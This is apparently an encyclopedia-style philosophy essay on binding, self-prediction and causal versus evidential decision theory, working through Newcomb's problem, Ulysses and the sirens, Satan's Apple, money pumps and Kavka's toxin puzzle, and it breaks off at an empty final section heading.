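# Binding, backtracking and treating one's own act as fixed in decision problems

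## Decision problems and three ways an act can be fixed

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choices will lead to. It usually treats a choice as open until she makes it, but an act can be fixed beforehand in three ways. She may have committed herself to it earlier, she may know herself well enough to count on doing it, or the past and the laws of nature may leave her only one course, whether she knows it or not. Philosophers disagree about how such facts should bear on a choice, and much of the disagreement is tied to an older dispute between evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT).

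### Credences, utilities and trees

An agent's credence in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, a number from 0 to 1 that obeys the probability rules. Her utility for a possibility is a number measuring how much she values it. In the examples below, she cares only about money and values every dollar equally. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) defines a decision problem as an agent's current credences, her current utilities and the set of mutually exclusive acts open to her. Standard decision rules use only these inputs, so two agents with the same credences, utilities and options get the same advice, even if their histories differ.

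Choices often come in series, which are usually drawn as a decision tree. Each branching point is a decision problem, and each branch leading away from it is an act available there. The stock example is Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the sirens. In the tree in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, he can have his crew tie him to the mast and reach Ithaca somewhat humiliated, with nothing more to decide. Or he can sail unrestrained and reach a second branching point, within earshot of the sirens, where he either stays on the island for good or continues home with his dignity intact.

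Ulysses most wants to sail unrestrained and continue home, but he predicts that once he hears the song he will want to stay. A naive Ulysses counts every path through the decision tree as available, sets out on the best one, and ends up on the island. A sophisticated Ulysses works backwards from what he expects to choose later, sees that if he sails unrestrained he will stay with the sirens, and has himself tied to the mast.

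### Two ways to weigh an outcome

Both EDT and CDT rank acts by expected utility, an average of the utilities of the ways things might turn out, weighted by probability. Take a possible world to be a complete way things might be. Meacham writes the expected utility of an act *a* as a sum over all possible worlds *w*:

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*w* : *a*) × u(*w*)

Here u(*w*) is the utility of world *w*, and Cr(*w* : *a*) is a placeholder for how probable the agent takes *w* to be on the supposition that she does *a*. The two theories differ in the kind of supposition they use.

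EDT fills the placeholder with conditional credence, Cr(*w* | *a*), the agent's credence in *w* and *a* together divided by her credence in *a*. She treats "I do *a*" as if she had just learned it and revises her opinion about anything it is evidence for, including things long past. The best act is then the one she would most welcome learning that she performs.

CDT uses an operation called imaging. For each world that might be actual, the agent asks what would have happened there if she had done *a*, and moves her credence in that world to the world (or spreads it over the worlds) that would then have come about. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the difference between conditioning and imaging with a case from history. If Germany did in fact build nuclear weapons in 1944, we can infer that something stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, since we know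 he never did. But if Germany had built them, he probably would have used them. Conditioning corresponds to the first kind of supposition and imaging to the second.

There is an equivalent and often handier way to write the causal formula. David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), divides the possibilities into "dependency hypotheses", each of which is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. If *K* stands for such a hypothesis, then

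EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*K*) × u(*a* & *K*)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses and u(*a* & *K*) is itself an average if *a* and *K* together leave anything to chance. Her credence in *K* is unconditional: she does not revise it in the light of the act. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put the whole difference in terms of a hidden state *s* that the act cannot influence. In evaluating *a*, EDT gives *s* the weight P(*s* | *a*), and CDT gives it P(*s*).

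Causal decision theorists have written their formula in several other ways, which do not always agree. The earliest version weighs each outcome by the agent's credence that it would result if she did *a*. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives a case where this version fails. Suppose someone offers you a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, you have zero credence that you would lose $99 and zero credence that you would lose $100, so the formula gives the bet an expected utility of zero, as though it were harmless. Lewis's formula avoids this by using the chances that an outcome would have. The versions give the same expected utility when each act has a definite outcome and a few further assumptions, which Gallow spells out, hold. The boxes and bets that follow are cases of that sort.

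EDT and CDT also agree in most everyday decisions. The textbook describes a student who reasons that whether she passes or fails her exam, she will have had more fun if she does not study, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying. Suppose she values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2, and is 90% confident of passing if she studies but only 20% if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6. Both theories recommend studying, EDT because it is evidence that she will pass and CDT because it helps to cause her to pass. To separate the theories, we need a case where an act is evidence for something good but does nothing to produce it.

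### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised such a case, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take only the opaque box or both. Yesterday a predictor forecast your choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. Nothing you do now can change her prediction or whether she put the money in. You know all of this except what she predicted.

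| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's predictor is almost certainly right. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, makes it 99%, whichever choice you make, and the evidential sums are then short:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

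Taking one box is better under EDT by a wide margin. With these prizes, the predictor's accuracy only has to exceed 50.05% for one box to have the higher evidential expected utility.

Under CDT, the content of the opaque box counts as something your act cannot affect, so you evaluate both acts using the same credence *q* that the million is there.

- One box: *q* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

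Taking both comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever *q* is, so you need not settle how likely the million is before you choose.

People who favour one box point out that those who took one box almost always left with a million, while most of those who took both left with a thousand. You have stipulated that you want as much money as possible, and you can join either group. They argue that a way of choosing need only reliably get you what you want. Some add that if the predictor were certain to be right, the only possible results would be a million and a thousand, and nobody would need a theory to choose between them.

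In the table, each figure in the bottom row is $1,000 higher than the one above it. The prediction is already made, so you do better by taking both boxes whatever the predictor did. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this argument with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice is better for you. She will signal that you should take both whether the box is empty or full, so you know her advice in advance. It would be odd to go against it merely because she is not there to give it.

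EDT has another awkward consequence here, which the textbook sets as an exercise. If the predictor threatens to show you what is in the box, EDT implies that you should pay a large sum to stop her. Once you see the contents, even EDT favours taking both boxes. A good predictor will have foreseen this and left the box empty, so letting yourself look is very bad news.

Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972, gave the first form of the causal answer. He observed that an act can be evidence for a desirable state without contributing to it, and that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to perform the act. He accepted that someone who has taken both boxes should be willing to bet against finding the million, but held that they have no reason to wish they had chosen otherwise, because a different choice would have changed the fair odds on the million without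 changing whether it was there.

Two-boxers tend to end up poorer than one-boxers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they usually reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, and that one-boxers can prosper without having chosen well. The textbook compares one-boxers with business-class passengers, who are richer on average than economy passengers but did not become rich by buying the more expensive ticket. A one-boxer who got $1,000,000 could have taken $1,001,000 by choosing both boxes.

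This answers the charge only for someone who already thinks that a choice should be judged against what was in the boxes. The one-boxer can reply that Newcomb's table has the same flaw as the table of the student who skipped her revision, in which one row was better in every column but the columns were not independent of her acts. Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning needs independent columns, but the two sides mean different things by independence. Causalists mean that the act does not influence which column is actual, which is true of Newcomb's table, while evidentialists mean that the act is no evidence about which column is actual, which is false of it. Both sides accept the table and the record, so I do not see how either could win on the strength of those alone.

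Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% favoured taking two boxes and 21.3% one, and the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* gives 39.0% and 31.2% for 2020. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, attributes fifty-seven years without a consensus to the lack of detail about how the predictor makes her predictions. He argues that if she relies on ordinary statistical patterns, you should take both boxes. If she is nearly perfect, he argues, she must be simulating your thoughts, and you cannot tell whether you are the person or the simulation. Your choice might then cause her to put the million in the box, so even CDT favours taking one.

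### Commitment, assumption and determination

In the standard story, the content of the box is fixed and your act is not, but your act can also be fixed, in at least three senses.

An earlier commitment can fix an act. At ten, a student who wants to sleep locks her phone in a timed box that will not open before morning. At midnight she has no decision left to make about the phone. Ulysses at the mast is in the same position. Philosophers call this binding, which means committing oneself irrevocably now to a later course of action, so that no choice remains when the time comes. Binding is appealing in Newcomb's problem, at least for someone who can do it before the predictor makes her forecast.

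An agent can also take her act as given while she deliberates. A man in a supermarket is deciding whether to buy a large bag of crisps for the weekend. He knows he would finish it tonight if he bought it, so he treats that as a fact and leaves the bag on the shelf, even though nothing would have forced him to eat the crisps. He is reasoning about his later self as the sophisticated Ulysses does, much as he might reason about a greedy housemate.

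Treating the act one is deciding on as fixed is stranger, but an agent leaning towards taking both boxes may well ask how things look on the assumption that she will. If she follows EDT, she can't let herself become certain of that assumption. As Everitt and colleagues note, an agent cannot condition on an act with probability zero, so she could not evaluate taking only one box.

Finally, the past and the laws of nature can together fix an act. A woman in a café hesitates between tea and coffee and orders tea. If determinism is true, the state of the universe yesterday, together with the laws, already ruled out her ordering coffee. Yet she had not committed herself to tea, and while she hesitated she did not know which she would order. This case raises a difficulty for CDT that the locked phone does not, because the causal formula requires her to hold fixed whatever her act cannot affect.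 That seems to include yesterday's state of the universe and the laws, which together determine the act she is trying to evaluate.

A backtracking counterfactual is a claim that if a later event had been different, something earlier would have been different too. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep. If he had got up at six rather than eight, he would have gone to bed at ten rather than midnight. Causal decision theorists usually set such readings aside when they evaluate an act, so they hold that if you had taken one box instead of two, yesterday's prediction would still have been the same.

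## What it means to be bound to a later act

Ulysses, tied to the mast, and the student who locks her phone in a timed box each remove a later choice by physical means. Decision theorists want a more general notion of binding that covers any way of settling a later act in advance, and Meacham distinguishes two meanings it could have. On the first, an agent who can bind herself has an extra act available for each course she could follow later, and that act leads directly to the course's outcome. On the second, she has the same acts as everyone else but more willpower, so she always does what she planned.

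### Extra options or extra willpower

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne claimed that agents who follow standard decision theory do better if they can bind themselves. Meacham argues that such agents do better if binding gives them extra options, but not if it gives them extra willpower.

Suppose a diner always maximises expected utility and always carries out her plans. Before going out, she considers planning to refuse dessert. If refusing will have the higher expected utility when the trolley arrives, she would refuse even without the plan. If the cake will have the higher expected utility, she cannot carry out the plan, because by hypothesis she always maximises expected utility. Either way, she makes the same choice as a diner who maximises just as consistently but has no special willpower.

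Now suppose she can phone the restaurant beforehand and have the kitchen permanently remove dessert from her order. Phoning is a single act, which she evaluates by her credences and utilities at the time, and it may well be her best option. She doesn't have to act against decision theory, because she never faces a choice about the cake.

The argument against willpower assumes that a decision-theoretic agent maximises expected utility at every choice. Defenders of resolute choice reject this, holding that one may carry out an earlier plan because one adopted it. Meacham also notes that the two conceptions might merge. When someone with an iron will settles on a plan, one could describe her as choosing an act that leads straight to the plan's outcome. Her willpower would then be a way of having the extra option.

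Whether an agent has bound herself to a later act depends on whether she still has a choice when the time comes. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, compares binding to turning one's future self into an automaton. Suppose an agent binds herself to taking one box before the predictor makes a forecast. When the boxes arrive, she will take one, but she will be carrying out her earlier decision rather than making a new one. Schwarz thinks that nobody can rationally decide to take one box, but he can accept that a rational agent might end up taking one because she decided to bind herself when the content of the opaque box was not yet settled.

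### Building the binding closure

Meacham makes the idea of extra options precise with an operation on decision trees. Ulysses's tree is a simple example. Suppose that, while still in port, he values reaching Ithaca with his dignity intact at 10, reaching it humiliated at 7, and staying on the island forever at 0.

Ulysses faces one decision problem in port, where he chooses whether to be tied to the mast or sail free. If he sails free, he faces another when he is close enough to hear the Sirens, where he chooses whether to stay or sail on. By then, their song has changed his utilities.

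A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem, including all those Ulysses will never meet, so there are a great many of them. In this tree, however, they can differ only in what they assign to two problems, which leaves four cases:

| In port | Within earshot | Where the strategy leads | Value to Ulysses in port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mast | Stay | Ithaca, humiliated | 7 |
| Mast | Sail on | Ithaca, humiliated | 7 |
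| Sail free | Stay | The island | 0 |
| Sail free | Sail on | Ithaca, dignity intact | 10 |

The binding closure of the original tree adds one binding act for each row to the branching point in port, with an arrow from each act straight to the outcome in its row. Ulysses then has six acts in port instead of two. The closure also adds four binding acts to the branching point within earshot. He has already sailed free by then, so what a strategy assigns in port no longer makes a difference. Two of these four acts lead to the island and two lead to Ithaca with his dignity intact. An agent can bind herself, in Meacham's sense, if she is in a tree of this enlarged kind.

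In the original tree, the sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied to the mast and gets 7. In the closure, he picks the binding act for the last row and gets 10. Being tied to the mast also binds him, but the loss of dignity lowers his payoff by 3. In the closure, he can make the same commitment without that loss. The new acts available within earshot don't help him, because by then he wants to stay and would use them only to get what he already wants.

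A binding act cannot have exactly the same outcome as the strategy it replaces, because a different series of choices leads to each outcome. Meacham requires only that the outcomes match in the relevant respects, and he leaves open which respects those are. This could matter to Ulysses if he values having heard the song and then chosen to sail on, since no binding act can give him that.

An agent who binds herself to a strategy can still respond to news, but she has settled beforehand how she will respond. Decision problems include the agent's credences, so a strategy can assign one act to a sailor who has just heard a storm warning and another to a sailor who has not.

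People rarely settle everything in advance. A gambler who signs a casino's self-exclusion form can no longer play there, but she can still decide where to have dinner. For such cases Meacham introduces partial strategies, which assign acts to some decision problems and none to the rest. A partially binding act leads to a copy of the original tree without the acts that conflict with the partial strategy. In port, Ulysses might bind himself to a partial strategy that assigns "sail on" to the problem within earshot of the Sirens and nothing to any other. He would still have to choose between the mast and sailing free, but if he sailed free, he could only sail on home. So he would sail free and get 10, just as he does with a complete strategy.

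An agent who could survey every comprehensive strategy would not need partial ones, because whatever she would later choose in the cases a partial strategy leaves open is already part of some comprehensive strategy. Nobody can list every comprehensive strategy, so actual commitments, such as the casino form, are nearly always partial.

### Satan's Apple

Ulysses needs to bind himself because the Sirens' song will change what he wants. Arntzenius and colleagues devised a case in which the agent's wants stay the same and she reasons correctly, but she still ends up badly off because she cannot bind herself.

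Satan cuts an apple in half, cuts one of the halves in half, and so on, until he has infinitely many pieces. In Meacham's version, he will offer Eve the first piece in a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he will have made every offer within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and piece *k* 1/2^*k*. She loses her place in the Garden of Eden if and only if she accepts infinitely many pieces, and that loss has a utility of −10.

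Eve knows all this. She is also sure that what she does about one piece neither influences what she does about the others nor is evidence about it. Let *s* be the total size of the other pieces that she will accept. Her choice about piece *k* then looks like this:

| | She accepts finitely many others | She accepts infinitely many others |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts piece *k* | *s* + 1/2^*k* | *s* + 1/2^*k* − 10 |
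| She refuses piece *k* | *s* | *s* − 10 |

If she accepts only finitely many other pieces, accepting this one keeps the total finite, and she stays in the Garden. If she accepts infinitely many others, she has to leave whether or not she accepts this one. Accepting is better by 1/2^*k* in both columns, so she accepts. The same table holds for every piece, so she accepts them all. The pieces together are worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and with the expulsion her total is 1 − 10 = −9. She could have had 0 by refusing everything, or 1 − 1/1024 (about 0.999) by taking only the first ten pieces.

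This could not happen if the penalty began at a particular number. Suppose Eve had to leave the Garden for taking more than a hundred pieces. After taking a hundred, she would see that one more would force her to leave, and she would stop. In Satan's version, no single piece makes the total infinite, so she never counts the harm when she calculates whether to take the present piece.

Meacham's stipulation that Eve's choices are no evidence about one another makes the case as bad for EDT as for CDT. The stipulation is demanding because Eve accepts every piece for the same reason, so accepting piece 37 would ordinarily be good evidence that she will accept piece 38. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, consider what happens without it. They replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece solely in her interests. Adviser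 37 cannot influence the others, so under CDT he should advise taking piece 37. But if he believes that the others think as he does, refusing his piece would be evidence that they will refuse theirs, and under EDT that is a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reason, as CDT requires. Without the stipulation, then, the case is a more serious problem for CDT than for EDT.

### How a binding act helps Eve

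Satan's piece-by-piece argument fails even if Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. Arntzenius and colleagues explain why with an example about clothes. Suppose you are choosing among finitely many outfits, and one pair of trousers goes better than any other pair with every combination of other clothes. At least one outfit must be best or tied for best, and it must include those trousers, since otherwise you could improve it by changing into them. Eve has no best selection of pieces, because she can improve any finite selection by adding another piece. The inference from "this piece is worth taking whatever else I take" to "I should take it" therefore fails. They conclude that in infinite cases rationality does not require choosing one's dominant options.

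That leaves open how many pieces she should take. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that she might aim for some very large finite number, which is vague but is about as much guidance as the case allows. Meacham proposes that when no act is best, an agent may choose any act whose expected utility is within some tiny margin of the upper limit. Eve's limit is 1, so with a margin of a thousandth, ten pieces would be enough.

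When she has to decide piece by piece, she should refuse the first piece if she believes that taking it would cause her to take all the rest and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all. But if she is always certain that her present choice has no influence on later ones, she cannot restrain her later choices by refusing now. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is then rationally required to take every piece, and so to get herself expelled.

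Announcing a plan does not help Eve. She might declare at the start that she will take the first million pieces and no more, but once she has eaten the millionth she is free to revise the plan, and the next piece is still worth having. They also deny that Eve's sequence of choices could be irrational if each choice in it is rational. They argue that people face decisions one at a time, and that a norm that applied only to whole sequences would give Eve no motive to refuse any particular piece. In their view Eve suffers "not for [her] irrationality, but for [her] inability to self bind". Meacham derives the Binding Principle from this view, according to which a bad result that arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves does not count against a decision theory.

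If Eve can bind herself, she has many more options when Satan makes his first offer. For example, she can take the piece and leave her later choices open, or commit herself irrevocably to taking the first million pieces and no others. In effect she is choosing all her pieces at once again, so she can have nearly the whole apple and stay in the Garden.

Even so, Eve need not use a binding act at any particular offer. If she expects to bind herself at the next one, taking the present piece without commitment has an expected utility as close to 1 as that of the binding acts, so Meacham's threshold permits it. The same is true at the next offer. If she kept putting it off, each time confident that she would bind herself next time, she would end up with every piece, even though she could have bound herself at any offer.

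Binding must also be extraordinarily reliable to help Eve. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with this observation. Suppose Eve has bound herself to refuse all further pieces, but at each offer there is an independent one-in-ten-million chance that she slips and accepts. Over infinitely many offers, she will with probability 1 slip infinitely often and lose the Garden anyway. A small chance of slipping is harmless only if it shrinks fast enough. If it halved with every offer, the expected number of slips would be finite, so with probability 1 she would slip only finitely many times and stay.

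Schwarz takes the lesson of these puzzles to be that an ideally rational agent needs a capacity for binding, and he has some sympathy with that view. Arntzenius and colleagues actually make a weaker claim. They think rational agents should welcome the capacity if they can get it, but they deny that lacking it makes anyone less rational.

### Discontinuity at infinity

Eve's trouble has a mathematical source that is easier to see in another puzzle from the same paper. A bank offers a man ten roubles, numbered 1 to 10, if he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he has. Half an hour later it offers him the next ten on the same terms, and so on at shorter and shorter intervals. He gains nine roubles each time, so he has 9*n* after *n* offers. But in the limit, after an hour and infinitely many offers, he has nothing, because he has burned every rouble at some point.

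Arntzenius and colleagues say that the man's mistake is to judge each offer without asking which later ones he will accept, but Eve does ask this and is no better off.

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this pattern discontinuity at infinity. It arises when an infinite sequence of choices, each of which seems reasonable, converges to a limit whose utility is much lower than the value the utilities in the sequence approach. Let plan *n* be the plan of taking exactly the first *n* pieces. The plans' utilities are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …, which approach 1. The plans converge to the plan of taking everything, in the sense that for any given piece, all the plans from some point on include it. But taking everything has a utility of −9, which is 10 below the limit of 1.

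Eve's preferences therefore resemble circular ones. She prefers one piece to none, two to one, three to two and so on, yet she prefers none to the limit of the series. Philosophers often argue that circular preferences are irrational because they expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades she makes willingly that leaves her with what she started with and less money.

A trader could do this to Eve too. Suppose she starts with the plan of taking nothing, and he charges her half the value of each piece, in units of utility, to add it to her plan. She gains on every trade, and the fees add up to 1/2. After infinitely many trades she plans to take everything, and she would pay almost 9 to return to her original plan of taking nothing.

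Eve likes apple and would hate to lose the Garden, and neither preference is odd in itself, as ordinary circular preferences are. Each of her plans has a definite utility, so her preferences among any finite set of them are not circular. Bartha and colleagues consider whether binding or a theory of how deliberation develops could save such agents. They conclude that if neither does, the examples show that money-pump arguments are invalid.

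Binding protects only some agents. Bartha and colleagues observe that any norm against taking all the pieces must apply only to agents who can bind themselves. An Eve who cannot is still exposed to the money pump, though she has the same preferences as an Eve who can. If exposure to a money pump proves that preferences are irrational, the same ranking of plans would be irrational in one Eve and sensible in the other, which is a strange result for an argument meant to find fault with the preferences themselves.

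Their other candidate lets Eve revise her credences about her own later choices while she deliberates. She becomes more confident that she will take a piece when taking it looks better, and less confident when refusing it does. They prove that her credences stop changing only when, for every piece, she is certain whether she would take it if she had taken all the earlier ones. But any combination of such certainties is stable, including certainty that she will take every piece, because their updating rule never changes a credence of 0 or 1. Eve can therefore remain certain that she will refuse a piece even when she calculates that taking it is better. Whether she stays in the Garden can thus depend on her initial credences.

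One can also use the pump to argue that Eve's preferences are at fault after all. Kowalczyk (2021), in *Transfinitely Transitive Value*, extends the usual consistency requirements on rankings to infinite sequences. One of the extended requirements, which he credits to Bartha and colleagues under another name, is that if every item in a converging sequence is better than the one before, the limit is not worse than the first. Eve's ranking violates this requirement. Kowalczyk, who is writing about the ethics of creating people, holds that money-pump arguments can support such requirements just as they support the ordinary ones.

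He grants, however, that the appeal of these requirements depends on what closeness means, since a sequence converges only if its members get arbitrarily close to the limit. Eve's plans get close to the plan of taking everything in terms of the pieces they include, but not in terms of what she cares about, because each of them lets her stay in the Garden and taking everything does not. It is hard to say what she should like more or less to be rational, so it is more plausible that the pump works because of her situation than because of a flaw in what she wants.

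### Whether an intention is enough

Eve's announcement that she would stop after a million pieces did not bind her to stop. In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a case in which the intention itself matters more. It grew out of his work on nuclear deterrence, where a government may want to intend to retaliate even though retaliating after an attack would do it no good.

*Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) reproduces a passage in which a billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to be paid. The money would be in your account hours before you were due to drink, and you are free to change your mind.

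Somers sets out a two-step argument that you cannot collect the money. First, by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will bring you only a day of pain, so you will not drink. Second, you can see this tonight, and nobody can intend to do what she knows she will not do, so you cannot intend to drink.

If the prediction that you will not drink is right, then an intention does not bind you. In the afternoon you can still either drink or not drink, and drinking has the same consequences as if you had never formed the intention. Under standard decision rules, a past intention can make a difference only by changing your present credences, utilities or options. The claim that you cannot form the intention adds a further difficulty, because an agent who cannot bind herself may be unable to have even the intention that was supposed to bind her.

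Willard-Kyle, in *Abraham, Isaac, and the Toxin*, finds the same structure in the biblical story in which God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. On this reading, Abraham has a reason to intend to kill Isaac but no reason to kill him. On one version of the reading, he cannot form the intention at all, which would make the story impossible.

Somers reports that the philosopher David Gauthier disputed the prediction that you will not drink. Gauthier suggested that if you did manage to form the intention last night, you are committed to going through with it, and that this commitment is what made the intention possible. He may be right about some people, but a strict expected-utility maximiser does not work this way, since in the afternoon she compares a day of illness with a day of health. Gauthier is arguing for a different way of choosing, and his argument does not give her a binding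 act.

Somers thinks that human psychology is pliable enough for people to win the money. You might make yourself forget that you can back out, or persuade yourself that the billionaire is lying and will force you to drink. If you cannot bear to break your word, you might sign a contract with yourself. These methods may well work, but they do so by changing the afternoon's decision problem, not by making the intention binding by itself. If you have forgotten that you can back out, you no longer see refusing as an option. If you have signed a contract and would hate to break your word, refusing has a drawback that it did not have before.

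The toxin puzzle would be easy if you could perform a binding act. At midnight you would choose an act that made you drink the toxin later, and you would know that you were going to drink it. You would be ill for a day and gain a million dollars, which most people would consider a good bargain. But the billionaire requires that you remain free to change your mind, which rules out such an act.

An intention can do more in a case that Arntzenius and colleagues describe in a note. Fred must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and he wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. He cannot bind himself, and he is certain that what he says now does not influence what he says later. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time and might say "0" forever and get nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues assume that he could form an intention at the start to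 say "1" every time, and that forming it would make him more likely to win. They hold that he has been irrational if he has this ability and does not use it. Fred's intention can help him because it only has to break a tie, whereas Eve would rather have each piece that her plan requires her to refuse.

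## When causal and evidential agents would bind themselves

In Newcomb's problem, as in the toxin puzzle, the large prize depends on what someone else works out about the agent beforehand. If she bound herself to one-boxing early enough for the predictor to notice, she would get the million. Whether she should pay to bind herself depends on which decision theory she follows, when she gets the chance, and what she knows by then.

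### A contract that costs $300,000

Everitt and colleagues consider a case in which an agent, before facing the boxes, may pay $300,000 to sign a contract that makes her pay a further $2,000 if she takes both. She can still take both, so the contract does not bind her in Meacham's sense. Whatever is in the opaque box, taking both brings her $1,000 more than taking one if she has not signed, but $1,000 less if she has. A CDT agent who has signed will therefore take one box, by the same dominance reasoning that would otherwise lead her to take both.

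Suppose she can sign before the predictor makes a forecast. In the model, a signature leads the predictor to expect one box and put the million in it, so an agent who signs and takes one box ends up with $1,000,000 − $300,000 = $700,000. If she refuses to sign, the predictor is 99% accurate as usual, and the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that the opaque box is full. The expected values in dollars are:

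| Plan | Value under CDT | Value under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, then take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, then take both | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Refuse, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 |

A CDT agent compares $700,000 with $501,000 and signs. On these figures she would pay anything up to $499,000 for the contract.

The $501,000 figure overstates the value of refusing. It comes from the credence of 0.5, but the agent knows that if she refuses she will take both boxes, and the predictor will probably foresee this. Taking this into account lowers her credence that the box will be full after a refusal to 0.01. Refusing is then worth only $11,000 to her, and she would pay up to $989,000 for the contract. CDT permits this reasoning because she is not yet making the later choice, so she can predict it as she would predict anyone else's,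 and because her refusal, if she refuses, leads the predictor to leave the box empty. If *q* is her credence that the box would be full after a refusal, refusing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so she should sign at $300,000 whenever *q* is below 0.699.

After the forecast, signing cannot affect what is in the box. Her credence *q* that it is full is then the same whether she signs or not, and her best plan of each kind is worth:

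- Sign, then take one box: *q* × $1,000,000 − $300,000
- Refuse, then take both: *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Refusing is $301,000 better whatever *q* is. Even a free contract would cost her $1,000, because she would then leave the transparent box behind. So if the predictor makes the forecast at noon, a CDT agent might pay $989,000 for the contract at eleven o'clock and refuse it at one o'clock even if it were free, though she has learned nothing about the box in between.

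An EDT agent gains little from the contract at either time, because she will take one box anyway. Signing before the forecast would leave her with $700,000, compared with an expected $990,000 without the contract. Signing afterwards would leave her with an expected $690,000, assuming that her signature is no extra evidence about the forecast. In the model, signing early also removes the 1% risk that the predictor wrongly expects her to take both boxes. Removing that risk is worth $10,000 to her, so she would sign early if the contract cost less than $10,000.

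### Seeing what is in the boxes

An EDT agent needs to bind herself when she will learn what is in the opaque box before she chooses. In another of Everitt and colleagues' cases, the agent may look into the box first. A CDT agent is indifferent to looking, since she will take both boxes anyway. An EDT agent would also take both after looking, because her choice would no longer be evidence about the contents. She therefore prefers not to look and takes only the opaque box, for an expected value of $990,000.

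How much she would pay to keep the box closed depends on what she treats as evidence. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of extending EDT to a series of choices. An agent can condition only on her next act or on her whole policy, which specifies what she will do after anything she might observe. In their model, an agent is as likely to look into a full box as into an empty one. If she conditions only on looking, she still gives the million a probability of 0.5, so looking and then taking both boxes is worth $501,000 to her, and she would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking. If she conditions on the whole policy, her taking both boxes is strong evidence that the box is empty. The same plan is then worth only $11,000, and she would pay up to $979,000 to avoid it.

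For an agent who conditions on her whole policy, looking and then taking one box whatever she sees is worth $990,000, the same as not looking. But she cannot count on carrying out that plan, because after looking she would rather take both. If she could bind herself to the plan, she could look safely and would not have to pay anyone to keep the box closed.

Meacham discusses a version of Newcomb's problem, due to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can't avoid seeing what is in them before she chooses. EDT and CDT now each recommend taking both boxes. A nearly infallible predictor will have foreseen this, so followers of either theory usually find only the thousand dollars.

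The predictor must be able to forecast correctly, so the case excludes agents who would take one box if they saw it empty and both if they saw the million. Such an agent would do the opposite of whatever the predictor expected. An agent who would take one box if she saw the million and both if she did not is harder to classify, since she would make either forecast come true. Meacham assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves her box empty.

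If an EDT agent can bind herself before she sees the boxes, she will bind herself to taking only one, because doing so is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it and put the million in. With a 99% accurate predictor, she expects $990,000 if she binds herself and $11,000 if she stays free and takes both, so she would pay up to $979,000 to bind herself.

She can do this even after the predictor has made the forecast, as long as she has not yet seen the result. A CDT agent in the same position would refuse, because binding herself to one box would cost her $1,000 and could not put any money in it. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes both theories as inconsistent over time in a similar way. Until the predictor has examined the agent, CDT recommends paying to commit to one box. EDT recommends this until the agent sees the contents.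 Once its own cutoff has passed, each theory recommends taking both boxes.

The transparent version also helps to distinguish EDT from the idea that being committed is beneficial. Schwarz reports that many of his one-boxing undergraduates agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning supported taking one box even when both boxes were transparent. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the predictor will put the million in. That is a good reason to bind oneself beforehand, but no reason to leave the thousand behind once one can see the million and is still free to choose.

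### A forecast from before the agent was born

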